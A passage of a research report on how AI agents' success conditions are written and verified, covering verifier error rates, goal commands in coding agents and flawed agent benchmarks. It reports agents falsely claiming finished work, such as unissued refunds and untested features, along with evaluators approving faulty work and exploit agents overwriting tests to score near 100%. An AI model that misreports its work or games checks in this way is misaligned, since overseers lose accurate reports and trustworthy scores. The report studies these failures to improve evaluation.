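Let b be the share of attempts that truly succeed. The verifier accepts a share f of the failed attempts (the false-pass rate) and rejects a share m of the successful ones (the false-fail rate). Of all attempts, it correctly accepts b(1−m) and wrongly accepts (1−b)f. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is therefore

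b(1−m) / (b(1−m) + (1−b)f)

Suppose f is 0.10 and m is 0.05. The table shows what happens to 2,000 attempts by a fairly capable agent (b = 0.30) and by a weak one (b = 0.05).

| | b = 0.30 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 600 | 100 |
| Successful attempts accepted | 570 | 95 |
| Failed attempts | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Failed attempts accepted | 140 | 190 |
| Real successes among accepted attempts | about 80% | about 33% |

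The verifier is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because the weak agent fails so often that even the 10% of failures the verifier wrongly accepts outnumber the agent's successes. A team that knows only that its check is "90% accurate on failures" can't tell how far to trust an accepted attempt.

When successes are rare, reducing false passes helps much more than reducing false fails. For the weak agent, halving the false-pass rate raises the share of passes that are real successes from 33% to 50%, while halving the false-fail rate raises it only to 34%.

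The arithmetic also weakens Cook's hope that easy checking makes up for unreliable work. If attempts are independent, an agent with b = 0.05 that retries until the check accepts something will need about seven attempts on average, and the accepted attempt will have only a one in three chance of being a real success. With a perfect check, the agent would need 20 attempts on average, but the accepted result would be correct.

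A second check helps to the extent that its errors are independent of those of the first, as with MAKER's votes. If they are independent, each passed check with these error rates multiplies the odds of success by (1−m)/f, or 9.5. The weak agent starts with odds of 1 to 19. After it passes two checks, the odds are 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

### When agents wrongly claim to be done

The easiest verifier to use is the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured how often agents claim to have completed work when they have failed. It examined 9,876 attempts by eight families of models at the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, 1,730 of which the benchmark had marked as failures. In 616 of these failures, or 36%, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, in words such as "your refund has been processed". In 44%,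 the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a human, and the rest were unclear.

These are shares of the failures, and the 616 false claims make up about 6% of all attempts. The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found the claims by searching the last messages for typical phrases. A failing mark shows that the final state was wrong, but some of what the message says may still be true. If an agent refunds the lamp when the customer wanted a new one, and truthfully reports the refund, the search could count its message as a false claim. The labels agreed with a person's in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures, so the method seems good enough for a rough estimate.

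False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer can see whether her phone has service. A second observer may therefore discourage false claims, or prevent them by telling the agent that the problem remains. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the telephone tasks are the only ones of their kind in the study and produced just 15 false claims.

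The study also used AppWorld, a test in which agents work with simulated email, payment and shopping apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had such a record. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and from only two agent designs. Advani left out two other designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished. Anyone can read their status field, but it contains no information about whether the work succeeded.

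Advani then asked language models to read the τ²-Bench transcripts and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The table gives the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. For the right-hand column, the judge also received the task's full specification, which the agent never saw.

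| Judge | Transcript only | With the task specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.528 |

Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed but failed to use it, and compares Sonnet's score of 0.632 with the specification to its score of 0.640 without the specification and without the agent's last message. The table's comparison is fairer to the specification because the last message was present both times. The specification may have helped Sonnet a little, though with about 200 attempts the gain could be chance, and no judge came close to being reliable.

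The judges seem to have trusted confident language. When Advani had them compare false claims with honest admissions of failure, they consistently rated the honest agents as more suspicious. A shop that used such a judge to choose between two agents might therefore pick the one that hides its failures.

A simple statistical program that learned from word frequencies did much better than the judges. If a reviewer could check only 10% of the attempts, the program's selection would contain 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection. However, half of the attempts the program flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, both the program and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

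All of these verifiers read a record of the conversation, much of which the agent wrote. None could check the airline's database for the refund. For work where mistakes have serious consequences, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the environment.

### Defining success for each kind of work

Newer models have the same weakness. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol could estimate the probability that an agent had succeeded, using the record of its attempt. On 975 attempts at office work such as handling personnel files and calendars, the model's stated confidence was off by 58 percentage points on average. It scored 0.50 at telling successes from failures, the same as random guessing.

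King and colleagues got better estimates by having a model break the statement "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. The model looks for evidence on each claim in the record and assigns the claim a probability, and the method multiplies these probabilities to get an overall estimate. In one case, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. Individual claims, for example that the agent had opened a case or notified the employee, each had a probability of 0.93 to 0.96. Multiplying these with the probabilities of claims about the system's integrity and the company's policies gave an overall probability of only 0.58.

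With Qwen-3.8 27B, a much smaller model, this method reduced the average error on the office tasks to 13 points. It cost 4 to 7 cents per attempt, while the attempts cost between 15 cents and $1.06 on average, depending on the type of work. But the method scored only 0.62 at telling successes from failures. Its estimates are more realistic on average, which helps a manager decide how many attempts to review, but they are a poor guide to which ones to review.

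King and colleagues also report that defining success precisely in each domain was important. For software repair, the agent must implement everything the request states or implies without breaking anything that worked before. For office work, it must achieve the user's main objective, keep the system's records consistent and follow the policies on permissions and procedures. Without such a definition, a judge may rely on its own assumptions, for instance about whether the job includes documenting the code well.

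This advice is sensible, but it is based on the researchers' experience, not measurement. They gave the same definitions to every judge they prompted, so the experiment doesn't show how much the definitions helped. Some of those judges still did badly, which shows that a good definition isn't enough if the judge can't find or weigh the evidence.

### When the evidence is missing

If the payment service is down when the shop's script checks for a refund, the script finds none and returns "no", even though the agent may have paid it correctly an hour earlier. A third verdict, "evidence unavailable", would separate this case from a real failure. Mansoor and colleagues' check can similarly return "unknown".

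King and colleagues' method makes this distinction for individual claims. It labels evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified, and its instructions state that missing evidence makes a claim uncertain, not false. For example, a coding agent may repair a function but give up on running the project's tests because a required package won't install. The record then doesn't show whether the repair broke something else.

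*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that play Minecraft, gives only pass or fail verdicts, but its records distinguish failure from missing evidence. If the game doesn't report a fact that a check needs, the check counts as failed or the missing number counts as zero. The record stores the data the verifier received, so a researcher can later find out whether the agent lacked an item or the game didn't report it. The benchmark also separates stages that the agent failed from stages it never reached.

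Song and colleagues looked at 42 attempts by each agent on chains of tasks that begin with collecting wood. The three best agents each got as far as making planks in 20 to 23 attempts, and as far as the crafting table in at most two. A low score on the later tools is therefore weak evidence that these agents couldn't make them, because they rarely got to try.

Missing evidence can also distort a success rate. Suppose the shop checks 100 complaints and gets 70 passes, 10 fails and 20 cases without evidence. Even if every pass and fail is correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Counting the 20 as failures gives 70%. Leaving them out gives 87.5%, which is right only if the missing cases succeeded at about the same rate as the others. They may have failed more often, since a crash can both ruin the agent's work and delete the log.

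The shop needs a rule for what happens after the third verdict. The script could try again after an hour and pass the case to a clerk after a day. If evidence is missing because the agent deleted it or failed to record it, the shop should count the task as failed. Otherwise, an agent whose work has gone wrong would do better to leave no trace of it.

### Deriving the check independently

A check can also miss a mistake in the work because it repeats that mistake. If an agent writes a refund function that doesn't account for discounts and then bases the tests on its own code, the tests probably won't account for discounts either, and the function will pass them despite the error.

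*SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this. It turns written laboratory procedures into tasks for simulated robots. One agent reads the procedure and lists its steps and objects. A second agent uses this list to write the robot's program, and a third uses it to write the success conditions for each step. The third agent never sees the program, so it can't adapt the conditions to what the program does. If the robot has to pour a liquid into a beaker, for example, the agent must work out from the procedure what should be true afterwards.

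The system then tries the program in the simulation and accepts the task only if the program runs, the conditions hold in the right order, and another model finds that images of the run match the original procedure. In a trial with 100 tasks, 58 passed all the checks the first time. Another 23 passed after automatic corrections and repeated runs, and people fixed the remaining 19, taking a minute or two for each. Qin and colleagues didn't compare these results with conditions written by an agent that had seen the program, so the trial doesn't show how many errors the separation caught.

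The separation is also incomplete, because both agents work from the same list of steps. If the first agent misreads the procedure and lists the wrong liquid, the program will pour that liquid and the conditions will require it. The model that looks at the images may notice the error, since it compares them with the original procedure, but two colourless liquids look the same in an image.

The manager made this kind of mistake on order 1182. A second employee who wrote the success condition from the manager's instructions would also have required a refund, but one who started from the customer's message and the shop's policy would have seen that the choice was the customer's.

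## How the definitions shape planning

So far the shop has used its success condition to judge the work afterwards. An agent also needs the condition before it starts, because it can't choose between actions without knowing what they should achieve. On order 1182 it could look up a price, close the ticket or send a voucher, and the shop's records alone don't determine which of these it should do next.

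### Planning from a goal formula

STRIPS, an early automated planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, takes three inputs: the facts that are true at the start, the available actions, and a goal formula that should be true at the end. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) has given researchers a shared notation for such problems since 1998. A planner's "goal" is a condition on the final state, so it corresponds to what this report calls a success condition, not to what the user wants.

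Each action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true (add) and a list of facts it makes false (del). If s is the set of facts that are true now, action a produces the new set

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are true when its turn comes, and the goal formula is true after the last one. Suppose the shop's planner has these five actions:

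| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lamp's price | The order is on file | The price is known | |
| Check the returns policy | The order is on file | A refund is permitted | |
| Pay $25 | The price is known, a refund is permitted, and no remedy is on record | A refund is on record | No remedy is on record |
| Tell the customer | A refund is on record | The customer has been told | |
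| Close the ticket | The ticket is open | The ticket is closed | The ticket is open |

Suppose the goal formula is "A refund is on record and the customer has been told". The planner can work backwards from it. Only the message to the customer makes the second clause true, and it can be sent only after a refund is on record. Only the payment puts a refund on record, and it can be made only after the price has been found and the policy checked. The shortest plan therefore has four actions: find the price, check the policy, pay, and tell the customer. The first two can come in either order.

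If the manager deletes the clause about telling the customer, the shortest plan ends with the payment, and the customer learns about the refund from her bank statement. If the formula is only "The ticket is closed", the shortest plan is just to close the ticket. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore fail every time with this formula, whereas using it as a check after the work lets only some failed attempts through.

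Now suppose the manager changes one clause of the original formula, from "A refund is on record" to "The remedy the customer chose is on record". No fixed sequence can guarantee this, because the planner doesn't know what she will choose. But if the manager adds two actions, asking her and sending a lamp, and changes the message's precondition to "A refund or a new lamp is on record", the planner can produce a plan with a branch:

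1. Check the returns policy.
2. Ask the customer which remedy she wants.
3. If she wants a refund, find the price, pay $25 and tell her.
4. If she wants a lamp, send one and tell her.

Classical planning can't express this plan because it assumes that the planner knows every relevant fact at the start and that each action has one predictable result. Contingent planning extends classical planning to express such plans.

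A language model reads the condition as part of its instructions and proposes what to do next, instead of searching through formulas. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can set a lasting goal for a long task. OpenAI's user guide *Prompting* explains that the goal's text is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion, so Codex uses the same words to choose its next step and to decide whether it has finished.

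### Dividing work to fit the available checks

A planner knows what each of its actions does, but someone who delegates work to another agent can't be sure of the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore proposes "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a piece of work only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is "too subjective, costly, or complex to verify", the delegator keeps dividing the piece until an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof, can verify each part.

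The shop's script can't check the task "Resolve the complaint" for order 1182. The manager could divide it into getting the customer's choice of remedy, applying that remedy and writing to her. If she makes her choice on a web page that the agent can't edit, the script can check the first two parts against the shop's records. It can also check that the message names the right remedy and amount, but not whether the message is kind, and dividing that requirement into smaller ones doesn't help.

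So the rule doesn't guarantee that every part will be verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper. For highly subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, they expect a person to specify what they value and give repeated feedback.

Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish two levels of freedom for an agent. In atomic execution, the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, such as "Pay $25 for the lamp on order 1182". In open-ended delegation, such as "Resolve the complaint", it may break up the objective and pursue its own subgoals. A mistake in the success condition spreads further here, because the agent uses that condition to write the conditions for its subtasks. If the manager has written "refund" as the success condition, the subtasks will be about refunds too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can travel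 down a chain of agents when each one carries out any request that its rules don't forbid. They want agents to question a request that is ambiguous in its context, even if it is technically safe.

Writing specifications and checking results takes time and money, so the framework has a "complexity floor", below which a task is so short, predictable and unimportant that the agent should simply do it. The shop's earlier estimates show where the floor might lie. Wrong remedies cost $3 per complaint on average, and payments to the wrong account cost 2.5 cents per refund. Paying a clerk $2 to check the choice of remedy is worthwhile if the check prevents more than two thirds of the mistakes, but the same check on the payment would cost 80 times as much as the loss it could prevent.

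Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition but report no experiment on it. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) build on it in a framework for judging platforms where people's agents serve outside clients. They add that the agreed service may continue after delivery, for instance if the agent has to maintain the code. They haven't tested their framework either.

A more basic objection is that dividing some work defeats its purpose. Suppose three agents each write one sentence of a shop's apology. One admits the mistake, another expresses regret and the third offers a new lamp. Each sentence can pass its check while the whole apology reads like a form letter. A logo can also have suitable colours, legible letters and a balanced shape and still be forgettable. In both cases the customer cares about a quality of the whole, which checks on the parts can't detect.

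The best reply is to judge the work on separate criteria without dividing the work itself. In an account from March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described trying this with web design. One agent built a complete page, and another opened it in a browser and graded it on four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Design quality covered whether the design felt like a coherent whole. The first agent then revised the page or started again, and this cycle ran for 5 to 15 rounds.

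The scores generally rose before levelling off, but the engineer sometimes preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The judging model had learned from examples the engineer scored, so its grades imperfectly reflected one person's taste. This is a weaker check than searching the payment records, and it probably wouldn't qualify under a strict reading of contract-first decomposition. But it seems better than cutting a design into pieces that a script can check.

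The criteria also influenced the work before grading. The engineer gave them to both agents, and even the first pages were noticeably better than those made without such a prompt. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages look more alike, which the engineer hadn't fully anticipated.

### Experiments with checked subgoals

In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) tested agents that had to pass a check on one subtask before starting the next. They wrote hierarchical task networks, the trees of tasks and subtasks used in automated planning, and wrote a sentence for each subtask stating what should be true once it was done. After choosing a flight, for example, the agent had to have a suitable flight's number and cost in its notes.

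The agent works in a folder of text files. It can read, write or add to a file, or request a check. When it requests a check, a language model compares the files with the sentence. If the model accepts the result, the harness moves on to the next subtask. If not, the agent receives feedback and continues. Each attempt can last up to 100 steps.

In each of 43 travel problems, the agent had to choose an outbound flight, then a return flight, then a hotel. Test programs written by people decided the final scores. For each step, the table gives the share of problems in which the agent had got everything right up to that point.

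| Model | Task network | Outbound flight | Both flights | Flights and hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120b | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss 120b | Yes | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Nemotron 70b | No | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 70b | Yes | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |

The improvement was large, but errors still accumulated. With the network, GPT-oss 120b found the right outbound flight in 35 problems, both flights in 26, and everything in 17. About a quarter of the attempts that got the first flight right went wrong on the second, and about a third of those that got both right went wrong on the hotel.

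Looping helps explain the score of zero without a network. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss 120b often alternated between reading the request and reading the specification until it ran out of steps. In some problems, they could reduce the looping by adding a clause to the final goal that required the agent to have notes on both files as well as solve the request. Changing the goal condition was enough to change what the agent did first. Because of the looping, the comparison between running with and without a network partly measures how well the network prevents this one behavior.

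The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks, because the networks also specified the steps and their order, and the main comparison has no version with the steps but without the checks. Networks written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped, but their results compared with the human-written ones were mixed.

Hsiao and colleagues also state that dividing a task helps only if the product of the subtasks' chances of success exceeds the chance of doing the whole task at once. If an agent succeeds at the whole task 40% of the time, four equally hard subtasks would each need a success rate above about 80%.

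Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, separated the plan from its execution. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a chain and setting it as the user's home store. A model wrote a list of subgoals, then tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and opening pages. After each subgoal, a model checked whether the intended effect had occurred. If repeated attempts failed, the agent could revise the plan once.

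One test isolated execution by giving the agent plans based on experts' annotations. With gpt-5-nano, the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. It succeeded at 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even with a good plan, the agent failed most of the tasks with each model. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist.

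These were small, cheap models from 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison between types of plan may remain useful for longer. When gpt-5-nano wrote its plans in the style of PDDL, 84.6% of the steps matched part of the expert plan, compared with 70.6% when it used ordinary sentences. The PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 subgoals instead of 5.5, though the expert plans averaged only 3.0. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the formal style discourages irrelevant steps.

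After the agents had explored a site and revised their plans, the plans resembled the experts' less closely but worked better, so agreement with an expert's plan isn't the same as success. Dividing a subgoal further often made an impossible subgoal achievable, but it could hurt when the subgoal was already compact.

### When an agent should stop

An agent that chooses each action as it goes has no final planned action to stop at, so it needs a rule for stopping. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an influential one in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their theory, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If the goal depends on a reason, the agent may also drop it when it no longer believes the reason holds. For example, if the customer writes that she has bought another lamp, the shop's agent can stop trying to send one.

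All these rules refer to what the agent believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has issued a refund will stop too early. This is one source of the false completion claims in the previous section. An agent that can never be quite certain it has finished may stop too late.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. Suppose a program controls the broom and scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The program always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Since the score is 1 or 0, the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full.

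The broom can still have a reason to add water when the cauldron is full. Its sensor could be faulty, or the cauldron could have a slow leak, so the probability of success stays slightly below 1. Another bucket raises that probability a little, and flooding the floor doesn't lower the score. An agent can therefore keep spending effort on making success more certain, even though a yes-or-no condition limits how much success is worth.

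The shop's agent could do the same with its records. Suppose it has paid the $25 and is 99% sure that the payment went through. If each check halves its doubt, the first raises its confidence by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, and so on. The gain never reaches zero, so an agent that maximizes only the probability of success never stops checking.

Including the cost of effort gives the agent a reason to stop. If a missed refund costs the shop $30 and each look costs one cent, the first look is worth 15 cents, the fourth about 1.9 cents and the fifth about 0.9 cents, so the agent should look four times. But somebody has to put a price on every effect that matters, because the agent will ignore any effect that has none.

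A probability threshold, such as "Stop once you are 99% sure", lets the shop's agent stop right after the payment. But it doesn't rule out extreme ways of reaching 99%, such as diverting a river through the workshop to fill the cauldron. The threshold also depends on the agent's estimates, which may be as inaccurate as those King and colleagues measured.

A budget is cruder but easier to enforce. The harness can end the run after 20 turns, two hours or $5 without access to the agent's beliefs. But a budget doesn't show whether the task is done, and an agent can still make a harmful mistake within it, such as cancelling the wrong order on its second turn.

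The cauldron example describes an ideal maximizer, but many real agents have the opposite fault and stop too early. The Anthropic engineer reports that some models wrap up their work when they believe they are running out of room for text, a habit called "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that the harness had to start a fresh session with a written handover. A fixed budget doesn't correct this, so the agent also needs a condition that specifies when it must not stop.

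An agent also needs permission to report that the task can't be done. Otherwise, an agent with an impossible task can only use up its budget, break a rule or falsely claim success. An agent could misuse this permission to give up on a task it could have done, so the report should list what the agent tried, what blocked it and what would let it continue.

"Impossible" is also a stronger claim than the shop usually needs, because it covers every route, including ones the agent hasn't thought of. It may be enough to know that no permitted route is worth trying. Suppose success saves the shop $2 of a clerk's time and another attempt costs 5 cents. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 2.5% chance of success. Below that, the agent should pass the complaint to the clerk.

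### Goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

Two widely used coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, now have a `/goal` command that lets users set a success condition and leave. Codex gained the command on 30 April 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the Claude Code version. Both agents start another turn whenever the condition isn't met, but they handle stopping differently.

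| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges completion | A separate, smaller model | The agent itself, after an audit |
| Evidence | The conversation so far | Files, tests, logs and other results |
| No way forward | The judge can return "impossible" | The agent stops and reports what blocks it |
| Budget | The user can write a limit into the condition | The harness keeps it separate from completion |

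A separate judge has an advantage over the agent because it isn't evaluating its own work. But Claude Code's judge can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as "All tests in this folder pass". Test results are safer evidence than the agent's own claims because the harness places them in the conversation, but the agent still decides which commands to run. If the condition also forbids changes to other test files, the judge can confirm this only if the conversation shows which files changed. Users who want a firmer check can have a script run after every turn instead.

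With Anthropic's suggested time limit, a user can write "All tests pass, or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, this condition becomes true on the twentieth turn even if every test fails, so a record that the goal was "achieved" wouldn't show whether the code works. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* avoids this problem by treating an exhausted budget as a different result from completion. When the budget runs out, the agent stops its main work, summarizes its progress and names the next useful step.

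OpenAI's guide recommends that a goal state six things: the outcome, the evidence that proves it, the constraints, the resources the agent may use, how to choose the next attempt, and when to give up. For order 1182, the manager could write:

"The payment or shipping records show the remedy for the lamp that the customer selects on the returns page. The kettle order stays unchanged, and no refund exceeds $50 without approval. Use only the order, payment, shipping and messaging tools. If a tool fails, read the records before trying again. If she hasn't chosen a remedy within two days, stop and report that."

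A goal can also be too narrow or too broad. In its guide, OpenAI gives "Fix the failing checkout test" as an example of a goal that is too narrow, because the fault may lie in other software that the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad, because nobody can check whether it has been achieved. OpenAI prefers a goal that requires the agent to make all the checkout tests pass without changing how other programs use the code. The agent can then look for the fault wherever it is, but it can't redefine success.

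For research, the condition may have to allow partial success. OpenAI describes a run in which Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper on training neural networks to manage trading risk. Codex rebuilt the calculations and trained new networks that came close to some published results. It couldn't repeat the original training exactly because the paper didn't include the random seeds or the saved networks. The goal required a report that separated confirmed, approximate and blocked results, so Codex could complete the task without claiming a full reproduction.

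Before a run, the security company Trail of Bits asks Codex to draft a goal, list the lazy ways a future model might satisfy it, and rewrite the goal to exclude them (*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, 2026). Asking how a model might lazily satisfy "The ticket is closed" would probably have exposed that condition's weakness before the shop used it. Trail of Bits also found that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it, so the company built a tool that records which lines Codex has read.

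### Harnesses for work that lasts hours

For larger projects, a single condition may be too vague to guide each step. An early Anthropic harness, summarized in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, therefore first turned the request into a list of features, often more than 200. Each entry described how to test the feature and was initially marked as not passing. Agents in later sessions could see which features remained, but they often marked features complete without testing them as a user would.

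The harness that the Anthropic engineer described in March 2026 divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator used the running program to look for faults. Before each stage of coding, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what the engineer called a "sprint contract". One contract, for a tool for designing game levels, contained 27 criteria.

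The planner's specification defined the product that the generator had to deliver but left most technical details to the generator, because the engineer feared that a wrong detail at this stage would cause errors throughout the program.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games, once alone and once with the harness. The version it built alone looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, it produced a game that the engineer could play, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. This is one pair of runs judged by one person, and the contracts were only one of several differences between the runs. The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it found real faults and then justified approving the work anyway.

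When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and their contracts. The new model worked on a music program for over two hours without losing track, so the work no longer needed to be divided, and the evaluator tested the result after the build. The planner was still useful because the generator built fewer features without it. The evaluator was still useful too, as it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't record any sound.

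## How the definitions shape evaluation

If the manager writes a poor success condition for order 1182, one customer may not get a lamp. In an evaluation, the same mistake distorts a score that people use to choose between agents or to decide whether a model is safe to release. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with automatic checks. Most readers look only at the percentage and never at the success conditions behind it.

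### Two conditions for a valid score

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions that a benchmark should meet:

- task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark sets out to test;
- outcome validity: the check accepts an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task.

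Each condition can fail in two directions. Suppose the shop wants to test whether an agent can apply its returns policy:

| Condition | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | An agent without the capability solves the task | Every customer in the test wants a refund and is entitled to one, so an agent that refunds everyone succeeds without reading the policy. |
| Task validity | An agent with the capability can't solve the task | The test's payment service is down. |
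| Outcome validity | The check accepts a failure | The script accepts any refund on the order, including one for the kettle. |
| Outcome validity | The check rejects a success | The script searches for "$25.00", but the payment service writes "$25". |

Outcome validity fails when a check passes an unsuccessful attempt (a false pass) or rejects a successful one (a false fail). A better verifier can remove both errors, but it can't fix a task that an agent can solve without the capability being tested, because the check already correctly reports whether the agent completed the task.

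Few real tasks could meet the first condition as worded. A capable agent still fails sometimes, and processing a refund requires reading, arithmetic, tool use and knowledge of the policy, so one failure doesn't show which of these was missing. In practice, the condition gives developers a reason to remove shortcuts and obstacles unrelated to the capability. Zhu and colleagues accept that some flaws are unavoidable and ask developers to report them and estimate their effect on the scores.

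### What an agent can score by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks, in the versions available in 2025. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Some of the flaws had large effects:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks it should refuse | 38% for doing nothing |
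| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | The matching of answers is too lax, and nobody had validated the judging model | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |

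In 38% of τ-Bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent should refuse, which leaves the airline's records unchanged, so the check accepts any attempt that doesn't change them. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38%, while a working agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

A single percentage doesn't show how different these agents may be. In a set of 100 tasks with the same mix, the agent that does nothing would pass all 38 impossible tasks and none of the other 62. Another agent might score 35 by solving 20 of the 62 and correctly refusing 15 of the 38. The airline could use the second agent, at least with supervision, but the benchmark ranks it lower. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show the difference.

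Zhu and colleagues first present the τ-Bench flaw as a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list it under outcome validity. Both classifications are defensible, depending on how we define success. If success only requires that the records are unchanged, the check is correct, but an agent can solve the task without knowing any of the airline's rules. If the agent must also tell the customer she can't change her ticket, the task is reasonable, but the check wrongly passes an agent that never replied.

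SWE-Lancer's tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passes. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, found similar weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's agent scored at or near 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The team built this agent to exploit the benchmarks, so its scores don't show how other agents earned theirs. But they do show that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't by itself establish that an agent solved any tasks.

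### Flawed tests in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and whether everything else still works. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems from the benchmark that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

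In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that weren't in the description. One problem is to improve a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior beyond what was described. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had repaired three at once, and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

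OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass those and every other problem were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 percentage points for measuring further improvement.

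GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A problem like this measures memory better than programming, because a model that remembers the published answer passes, while one that works out its own correct repair fails. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

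The audit provides less evidence about false passes because it covered only problems that o3 tended to fail. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without solving them correctly.

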